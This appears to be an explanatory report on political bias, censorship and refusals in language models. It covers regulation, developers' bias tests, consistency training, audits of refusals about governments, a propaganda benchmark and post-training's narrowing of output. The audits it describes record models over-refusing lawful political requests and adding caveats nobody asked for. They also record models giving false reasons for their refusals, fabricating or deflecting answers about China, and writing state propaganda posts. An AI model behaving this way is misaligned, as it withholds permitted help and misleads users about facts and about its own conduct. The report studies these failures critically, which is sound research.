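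The national standards committee described the assessment in a technical document issued in February 2024. A provider must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. In tests on samples of these questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The questions that a model must answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model that refused everything sensitive would fail. This may help explain why the Qwen models that Casademunt and colleagues studied often gave incomplete or false accounts instead of refusing, although nobody outside the companies knows how they trained for the assessment. The rules exempt research that isn't offered to the public in China, but a developer that publishes the weights of an approved model passes its behaviour on to users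 everywhere.

The American rules cover only what the government buys. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", a developer must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. A vendor can therefore largely comply by publishing its instructions to the model.

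The Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance in December 2025, giving agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply documents such as a summary of the model's training and limitations, and give users a way to report biased answers. The guidance sets no pass mark comparable to China's. The order can still affect the chatbots the public uses, because a company is unlikely to post-train a separate model for one customer. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's publication of its bias test in November 2025 with the administration's campaign against "woke AI", though Anthropic had been reporting political bias results since February.

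### How the two companies score their own models

OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal prompt includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative prompt includes the claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 grades every answer on the five behaviours and gives it an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

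The worst bias scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged prompts caused most of the bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. Refusals were rare. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, didn't score zero, so the scale's neutral point isn't attainable.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show any political bias. The figure is so low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's estimate would allow for bias in up to 0.17% of political answers. That would still be low, but the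 estimate relies on GPT-5 to detect bias in its own family of models.

Anthropic's test compares answers to paired requests from opposing sides. Its latest detailed results are for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. They were measured without a system prompt, so they reflect the effect of training more directly than the 2025 figures.

| Without a system prompt | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
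|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Refusals | 5.1% | 2.1% |

Anthropic says the improvement came from humorous stories that argue a position and requests to convince the user of something. Both tasks require a model to take a side, so earlier models seem to have been fairer when analyzing an issue than when arguing for one side. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported slightly more even-handed answers than its predecessor's. The company has since reported a score of 99% for its 5.5 models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found two of them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs. With so few pairs, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of 92%.

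Scores this close to 100% are weak evidence of which model is fairest, because the remaining one or two points are much smaller than the disagreement about what counts as even-handed. In the 2025 validation, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed as graders on 8% of pairs, and in a similar exercise human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

### What a developer's own test can miss

A model can look even-handed on one test and much less so on another. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated topics and showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok. In Anthropic's test seven months later, Llama 4 had a refusal rate of 9% and scored 30 points below Grok 4 on even-handedness. The companies used different prompts and definitions, so both results could be correct.

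The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that OpenAI never defines bias and instead measures several behaviours it wants to stop. This is a little unfair, since a list of behaviours is a workable definition, but the list leaves out differences between answers because OpenAI grades each one separately. A model could write a warm, well-sourced answer about one party and a correct but grudging one about the other, and both might pass.

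Anthropic's pairs are better suited to catching this, but the company acknowledges other limits. The test mostly covers American politics, gives every topic equal weight and evaluates a single reply to a short prompt. It also doesn't primarily measure accuracy, so two equally persuasive essays full of invented statistics could count as perfectly even-handed.

The tests also score caution differently. Anthropic reports how often a model acknowledges opposing views, and treats a higher rate as better. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats unrequested hedges and caveats as a failure to help. An unrequested caveat that acknowledges an opposing view can therefore improve a model's result on one test and worsen it on the other.

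### Consistency training

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, study bias that appears only when answers are compared. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it wrote a ten-point indictment. When they made the same request about Islam, it declined to give a "blanket attack", offered criticism of particular laws and movements, and stressed the diversity of Muslims. Either reply could be defended by itself, but the model treated the two religions differently.

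They measured this with 50 pairs of topics that play similar roles for the left and the right, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. A model argues for and against both topics in a pair, and a judge model gives two scores. Sentiment consistency compares the two answers for differences in framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective examples or uneven demands for proof. Helpfulness consistency rates how directly each answer does what the user asked. A model that hedges about everything will score well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while a model that enthusiastically adopts any position will do the opposite.

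They then trained Qwen3-14B, an aligned model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on about 500 prompts for each measure. For helpfulness, a judge simply rewards direct and thoughtful answers. For sentiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on every topic. The judge places the model's answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between these two anchors, and the midpoint earns the most. The reward is a product:

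reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

Multiplying the two scores keeps the model from scoring high by saying nothing. Suppose an evasive answer scores 1 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a useful but slanted one scores 0.2 and 0.8. The evasive answer would win by 1.1 to 1.0 if the scores were added, but it loses by 0.10 to 0.16 when they are multiplied.

The table shows the results, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The last column comes from Anthropic's public set of paired requests, which the training didn't use.

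| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

After training on about 1,000 prompts, a small model did better than every leading model in the comparison, so much of this asymmetry is avoidable. The training also carried over to a different test, in which Phan and colleagues had the model choose between outcomes that affected different groups of people. Its choices weighted the groups' lives more equally than before. Its policy preferences also moved somewhat towards the centre, though that wasn't the aim.

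Gemini and GPT-5.5 score 90% or more on even-handedness but only about 40% on sentiment consistency. A model can evidently give both sides similar amounts of help and still describe them differently. Some of the gap may also come from the judge's strictness, and GPT-5.5 judged its own answers in this comparison.

"Helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name, because the score averages individual answers and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that always helped the left and helped the right only half the time could match one that was moderately helpful to both. Grok 4.3 and Gemini score nearly the same on it but differ by 38 points on even-handedness.

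The training doesn't directly compare mirrored answers either. It rewards each answer for being near the midpoint between the anchors, which is supposed to produce symmetry. If Gemini's left-wing anchors are mild and its right-wing ones extreme, the midpoint will be too far to the right, and the trained model will learn to treat that point as balanced. Phan and colleagues audited the anchors for this reason, but they acknowledge that no person has written or labeled any of them.

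Written instructions alone achieved much less. Adding Anthropic's published instruction to be even-handed made Claude models' framing more consistent but reduced their helpfulness by about as much. This compares system prompts, not training. It suggests that telling a model to be balanced may partly just make it more cautious.

### The argument over neutrality

Anthropic's argument for balance is that a model which is more persuasive for one side, or won't engage with the other, fails to respect people's independence. Readers know that a newspaper columnist takes sides, and they can choose another, but a few models answer questions for hundreds of millions of people who may take them for neutral. Many users also seem to want balance. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people overwhelmingly saw popular models as leaning left, and they trusted answers more after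 a small change to the prompt made the answers more neutral.

A model's political lean may also sway people. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues in which short conversations with models reduced stated support for Donald Trump among about a fifth of his supporters.

Respecting users can also mean answering their questions. Requests about whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in Anthropic's October 2026 sample. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that in judicial races and ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding. These contests get the least news coverage, and a voter who is given only a list of considerations may end up guessing. A model could respect that voter's independence by asking what matters to them and then saying which option fits,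 without needing an opinion of its own.

Critics of balance worry that presenting two sides gives readers the impression that a question is open. When the evidence points one way, that impression is false even if every sentence is accurate. Studies of whether people trust balanced answers can't settle this, because people may also trust such an answer when one side is wrong. Defenders usually reply that both companies' rules require accuracy everywhere and balance only where informed people disagree.

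That reply works for purely factual questions, but many political questions mix facts with values. For example, whether rent control reduces the supply of rental housing is an empirical question on which there is a lot of evidence, but whether protecting current tenants justifies a smaller supply is a value judgment. A good answer would state the evidence plainly and leave that judgment to the user, but a model trained to treat the whole topic as contested could be vague about the evidence too. Training for truth and training for symmetry might even conflict. When Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements, most of the models also came to prefer left-leaning ones, and a developer who then corrects for the lean risks removing some of the accuracy. Phan and colleagues say their method leaves consensus positions alone, and point out that the midpoint on an issue isn't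 necessarily the consensus.

The most sceptical view is that there is no neutral baseline. Anybody who measures a lean has to choose a zero point, which can change the verdict, and anybody who tests for symmetry has to decide which topics mirror each other. A critic could, for example, defend some difference in tone between answers about Christianity and Islam because the two religions have different places in American society. Even the executive order on neutrality names diversity, equity and inclusion, which conservatives oppose, as its only example of ideological dogma. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and describes the ethical aims of Claude's constitution as "not fully neutral".

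This argument is convincing about political lean but weaker about fairness. If a model argues well for one side and poorly for the other, we can see the problem without knowing where the political centre is. Phan and colleagues similarly define bias as inconsistency, so someone who dislikes all animals equally isn't biased against cats. But a consistent model can be wrong, and someone still has to choose which pairs to compare. Phan and colleagues suggest that, instead of using the midpoint, developers could take policy preferences from a representative citizens' assembly, possibly one simulated by language models, though those models might not represent the public accurately.

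The base model isn't a neutral baseline either, even if nobody chose its lean. That lean comes from its training text and from whatever speaker the prompt suggests. Waight and colleagues' experiment with state-scripted news showed that a government can influence it by producing enough text.

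## What do deployed models decline to say about governments?

Chinese companies' models often decline to answer questions about Chinese politics. American models rarely refuse such questions, but several are much less willing to write a protest flyer against Xi Jinping than one against Donald Trump. The evidence comes from audits, in which outside researchers send prompts to a finished product and classify the replies. These audits measure the combined effect of everything a company did, from choosing the pretraining text to filtering the answers, so they don't isolate the effect of post-training, let alone refusal training.

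### Questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (February 2026), Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They took 145 questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations, except Ernie Bot, which received fewer. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

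| Model | Origin | Year | Questions refused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama 2 (uncensored version) | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

The other two American models, GPT-4 and the ordinary Llama 2, had refusal rates between 0% and 2.8%. Oddly, the highest American rate belongs to an "uncensored" model. The program also counted "I do not know" as a refusal, so some of these refusals may reflect missing knowledge. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

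Pan and Xu also measured how often answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they left out the key facts. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The rate was 8% to 22% for the Chinese models, with DeepSeek the highest, and 6% to 10% for the GPT models. The ranges overlap, and the automatic check agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

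BaiChuan's rate of completely wrong answers is low, at 8%, mainly because it refused so often. If the rates are shares of all replies, then BaiChuan was completely wrong on about a fifth of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek on about a third of its own.

The inaccurate answers took three forms: refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In a refutation, the model disputes the question. One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. In avoidance, the model deflects. A model asked about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and never mentioned the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. One fabricated answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for contributing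 to nuclear weapons technology.

Fabrication may do the most harm to someone who knows little about the subject, because they could mistake a false biography for a real answer, whereas a refusal would at least show them that something is missing. Restrictions can also affect nonpolitical questions. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

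### Are China's rules responsible?

Pan and Xu suspect that companies restrict their models to comply with China's rules for chatbots. But Chinese models also learn from different text, serve different customers and may have had smaller budgets. They made two comparisons to test these rival explanations.

The researchers first asked the same questions in English. If Chinese-language text caused the refusals, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

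The gap between the two groups of models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that the Chinese government allows people to discuss. A model that refused because it was weak, or because its customers wanted something else, should have refused these questions about as often as the more sensitive ones.

Neither comparison rules out the training data as an explanation. Waight and colleagues found that training on Chinese state-scripted news also affected a model's answers in other languages, though less strongly. Censorship has removed information from the Chinese web, especially about sensitive topics. Pan and Xu chose the less sensitive topics partly by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about them. Gaps in the training data would therefore also cause more failures on the sensitive questions.

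Deliberate restriction is the most likely reason for most of the Chinese models' refusals. A model that lacks information should tend to give vague or wrong answers, but these models often apologized and declined. Some censored models also still contain the facts they withhold. The cause of the inaccurate answers is less clear.

The release dates are also consistent with the rules increasing refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, is the only one whose tested version came out before the rules took effect in August 2023. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

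### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers more governments and newer models. The Board, which Meta funds through a trust, is an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026, its researchers tested ten commercial models from six companies. They chose five places where the authorities enforce laws against criticizing the government (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five where they don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

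The researchers sent each of the seven requests five times, always in English. Two of the requests asked for criticism, one in a protest flyer and the other in a satirical limerick. The target was a named leader, an office, an institution or the government in general. The models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The Board counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, so these figures include some deflection.

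| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models varied widely around this average. GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, and two models never refused. The pattern is avoidable, whatever its cause, because Google released one model that refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and another, under the same laws, that refused none.

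Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply follow local law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may be responding to Taiwan's dispute with China, or more generally to subjects that people describe as sensitive.

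The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, which may also have affected the results. Someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Bangkok could go to prison, so some caution is understandable, even though a refusal also makes it harder for people to protest. The Board worries that a demonstrator in Brisbane, Australia, might not get help with a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia, but its prompts didn't test that case. The researchers sent their requests from Australia but didn't include the user's location in the prompts. The limerick request didn't mention a protest, so it is a cleaner test of whether a model will criticize a government. Most models refused limericks less often than flyers.

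### The reasons models give

Models often explained their refusals with rules they didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In one refusal it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused every flyer against the Saudi crown prince, the king of Thailand and Xi Jinping.

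Gemini 3 Pro refused to write three of the five flyers against Xi Jinping and in one case gave the reason that it doesn't criticize specific world leaders. But it wrote all the flyers against the leaders of the United States, Britain, Japan, Chile, Taiwan and Turkey. When it refused requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting a monarch.

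The Oversight Board warns that such explanations aren't reliable accounts of why a model refused. A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation can be plausible but unrelated to the actual cause. A refusal that cites Thai law shows that the model associates the king with that law, but not that Google told the model to obey it. The confident wording of these supposed rules can easily mislead users.

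### Opinions about governments

Three other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion: whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. The models refused 41% of these requests for both permissive and restrictive places. They also refused requests to justify or satirize violence at similar rates, 94% for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones.

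Whether a model will write criticism of a government is a poor guide to whether it will give an opinion. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick but was among the models most reluctant to give an opinion, while Grok, Llama and the two DeepSeek models almost always answered. Gemini's behavior is consistent with the common rule that a model may write one-sided text for a user but shouldn't volunteer views of its own.

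When models did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of permissive places than those of restrictive ones. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. Llama 4 Maverick did both, though the answers seem contradictory. It advised against supporting restrictive governments because of human rights, but also said there were no good reasons to protest against many of their leaders and institutions.

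When the models found no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of 232 answers. For permissive governments, it mentioned risk in 12% of 145 answers. The models seem to have said no because they were judging whether protesting was safe instead of whether there were good reasons for it, and a user who sees only the word "no" can't tell which question they answered.

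DeepSeek's answers about China look more like favouritism. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about China were favourable to the authorities, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers about Turkey. However, the samples for individual models are small, and the overall results depend heavily on the few models that answered most often.

### Criticism or collective action

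The higher refusal rates for flyers suggest that models may be more cautious about organizing people than about criticism. King, Pan and Roberts found a similar distinction in a 2013 study of Chinese social media, where censors left a lot of harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together to act.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make the same distinction. They wrote 216 requests on 18 policy topics, such as pension reform. Half were for help organizing other people, for example in a petition or a strike, and half were for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. The requests either supported or opposed the government and were set in China, a foreign democracy or invented towns. Only the place names and the name of the government changed between settings. Everything the users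 wanted to do was lawful and peaceful.

These are the refusal rates for four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), averaged over all the settings:

| | Working alone | Organizing others |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposing the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The refusal rate rose by 27 percentage points on average when a request involved organizing others, and by 15 when it involved opposing the government. The models even refused to help organize support for the government more often than they refused to help one person criticize it. A general reluctance to help with organizing explains only part of this, because organizing raised the refusal rate by just 8 points for non-political events such as a charity book drive.

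The setting mattered most. The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those in foreign democracies and 28.5% of those in invented towns. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

The four American models in the test (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) also treated China differently, refusing 23% of the requests about it and almost none of the others. They refused 15% of the organizing requests and 0.5% of the solitary ones. The published figures imply that they refused about two thirds of the requests to organize against the Chinese government but only about a quarter of those to organize in its favour, whereas the Chinese models were cautious about organizing on either side.

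Comparing whole groups of models gave a weaker result. In a separate test on harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests than for non-political ones. But randomly relabelling which models were Chinese produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. When Liu and colleagues left out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared. The main experiment is more convincing because it compares each model with itself.

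The Chinese models also refused far more than a concern about collective action would require. They declined 42% of the requests in which one person wanted to criticize the government without organizing anyone. When the researchers asked the models to classify such requests, three of them correctly labelled 95% as not involving collective action. The models can distinguish criticism from organizing, but their refusals only partly follow that distinction. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer to refuse too much, because a forbidden answer is worse for them than an unnecessary refusal.

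When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, organizing had almost the same effect, at 29 points. But the models deflected in 23% of their answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English. They might recommend official channels or qualify an answer so heavily that it was little help. An audit that counts only open refusals would therefore make these models seem more helpful in Chinese than they are. Pan and Xu's refusal rates may be too low for the same reason, though their accuracy check should catch some of the deflections.

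### Refusing harm or refusing a topic

Refusing to write about politics can also prevent harm. Governments run campaigns to influence public opinion in other countries, known as information operations, and language models could write the posts for them cheaply. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in July 2026 by asking them to write social media posts promoting claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a post spreading the claim 9% of the time, and Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, did so 91% of the time.

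A low figure could mean that a model recognizes propaganda or merely that it avoids politics. To find out which, the researchers added two sets of 50 claims. One contained harmless facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, and the other contained well-documented claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests.

| Posts that kept the claim at full strength | Claims from information operations | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
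|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Kimi K3 was as unwilling to repeat documented claims about China as it was to spread propaganda, so testing it only on propaganda would have made it look like one of the safest models. DeepSeek V4 Flash was far more willing to promote claims from information operations than claims critical of China. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, showed almost no reluctance to repeat claims critical of China, so a model's country of origin doesn't determine how it treats these claims.

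Claude Haiku 4.5's low score for propaganda partly reflects general caution. The model often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, even to harmless facts, which the judge model counted as weakening the claim. Claude Opus 5 was also cautious about harmless facts, but it more often repeated claims critical of China.

The comparison would be stronger if it included claims critical of other governments. The GPT-5.6 models also repeated the claims about China 14 to 18 percentage points less often than harmless facts, which may reflect a general tendency to avoid criticism. Such a tendency could hardly explain the drops of 55 to 78 points in the Kimi and DeepSeek models.

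### What outside audits can't see

A model may have learned to refuse from its pretraining text or in post-training, or the company may have told it to refuse in the system prompt. A separate program, called a filter, can also block a prompt before the model receives it or replace the model's answer afterwards. An auditor who sees only the final reply usually can't tell which of these caused the refusal.

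Kimi K3's provider visibly filtered 55 of the 200 prompts with claims critical of China, returning an error message instead of an answer. This filtering doesn't fully explain the model's low compliance, since the published rates imply that Kimi complied with only about a third of the prompts that got through, compared with 88% for harmless facts. But Quelle and colleagues can't rule out further filters that leave no trace.

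Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for less obvious restrictions by reading the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before its answers. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had censored. For 12 topics, the service returned an error or an empty reply. For another 72, the reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of its key terms. Neither happened with any of 20 topics unrelated to China.

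The 72 cases show that the model had started working on the prompt, so a filter on incoming prompts can't be responsible. The model might have learned to drop the subject in its answer, or a filter might have replaced the answer. The measure is crude, because an answer can discuss a topic without repeating the prompt's words.

Running a model outside its developer's service gives better evidence of whether the model itself refuses, because the developer's filters aren't involved. The Oversight Board ran copies of the DeepSeek models on Google's servers with the platform's content filters switched off, and they still refused 30% or more of the requests to criticize restrictive governments. These refusals almost certainly came from the models themselves, as did those of Llama 4 Maverick, which also has public weights and ran on Google's servers.

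This still leaves open whether the cause was pretraining or post-training. Pretraining could play a part, as Waight and colleagues' work on state-scripted news suggests. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), raters found Claude Opus's answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's 84% of the time. Across 37 countries, the study also found that those with less press freedom tended to get more favourable descriptions in their own language than in English. But favourable descriptions aren't refusals, and the Board's prompts were all in English.

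In *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board doesn't claim to know the cause of these effects, but it suggests that inadequate checks by developers, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of them. For example, a company might train a model to avoid putting people at risk and never notice that the model then refuses to criticize the governments that create the risk.

Researchers could narrow down the cause with models whose weights are public:

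| Comparison on the same prompts | Effect it would isolate |
|---|---|
| The aligned model on the company's service and on the researchers' own computers | Filters and hidden system prompts |
| The aligned model and its base model, both on the researchers' computers | Post-training as a whole |
| Two models trained from the same base, with and without the refusal examples | Refusal training |
| Two models with different pretraining text and the same post-training | Pretraining data |

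A base model's refusals depend heavily on the prompt format, so researchers should test several formats and check whether the model treats requests about Xi and Trump differently in all of them.

Comparing models trained with and without refusal examples would also show whether political refusals can arise by accident. Researchers could train a base model to refuse only dangerous requests, such as requests for weapons instructions. If it then declined to write flyers about some governments but not others, it would be making that distinction without having been deliberately taught it. For closed models such as Claude and Gemini, only the companies can make these comparisons.

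### Developers' replies and newer models

The developers have said little in public about these findings. Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reports that several AI companies also did not immediately reply to the Associated Press about the Board's study. The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a law or company policy has influenced a refusal. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, points out that the Board has an interest in the outcome, since it is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta.

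These results may already be out of date for some companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five flyers against Xi, but the newer Claude Opus 5 was more willing to repeat claims critical of China than harmless facts. Posting a documented claim and helping a protest are too different for this comparison to prove that Anthropic's models have changed. Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of four American models that, as a group, refused many requests to organize against the Chinese government.

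The audits don't cover models from the last months of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Board has published its prompts, so anyone with access to the newer models could repeat its test. Adding a flyer for a protest in Brisbane would show whether the refusals are due to the risk to protesters or to the government being criticized.

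## Does post-training narrow the range of what a model writes?

Yes, when researchers give a model the same prompt many times, an aligned model's answers resemble each other more than its base model's do. Some of the lost variety was bad text, but in fiction and on contested questions, much of it was not. The studies measure post-training as a whole or one of its stages, and none isolates refusal training. Safety prompts were a small part of Olmo 3 Instruct's training data, so most of the narrowing in that model probably has causes other than refusal training.

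### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, chose tasks where a good answer has to be unpredictable. They compared the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to four aligned versions of each. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe: fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

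In the simplest task, models picked a random whole number from 0 to 10. Across 1,500 answers per model, the base models came fairly close to an even spread, though they chose 7 most often. The aligned models favored 7, as people do, by a much larger margin, and Llama-Instruct picked it most of the time. Post-training therefore seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the aligned ones spread them more evenly, partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats. The base models also produced three most often, while the aligned models most often produced none.

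West and Potts then had the models play two games against a program that could see the models' probabilities. In hide and seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched the one the model was most likely to pick. In rock paper scissors, the program played whatever would beat the model's most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

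| Model | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 71.4 | 71.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | −13.0 | −38.0 | −36.9 | −50.1 |
| Tülu after SFT | −18.2 | 6.2 | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Tülu after DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Full Tülu recipe | −55.2 | −33.6 | −40.1 | −33.6 |

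The program found the larger Llama-Instruct 69% of the time, compared with 24.5% for its base model. The larger Tülu model lost 45 points in hide and seek during fine-tuning and another 36 during DPO, so both stages made it more predictable. Real opponents usually can't see a model's probabilities, and a model can call a random number generator. The games are therefore a better measure of predictability than of how well a model would play against a person.

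In the last test, the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs from a set of 15 poems, five per model, and judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately.

| Topics won (of 4) | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tülu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original poem | 4 | 0 | 0 |
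| Most pleasant poem | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred poem | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The contest was small, with 720 comparisons, or about eight per poem on each question. Each question has only four winners, one for each topic. If the three models were equally original, the base model would have about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four topics, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But we can't conclude much about longer fiction from four-line poems by one family of models.

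Judges' preferences among poems correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). If the people who supply preference data share these tastes, preference tuning will reward pleasant poems and do little to reward original ones.

### Why preference tuning narrows output

The invented example from the opening section shows how a mild preference can almost eliminate the alternatives. When beta falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the balanced answer's share rises from about 81% to 99%, and advocacy falls from one answer in six to about one in 270.

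GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out when this happens. "Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model settling on one kind of answer. Their analysis starts from the relative probability of any two answers, A and B, at the optimum:

log(new A / new B) = log(old A / old B) + (reward A − reward B) / beta

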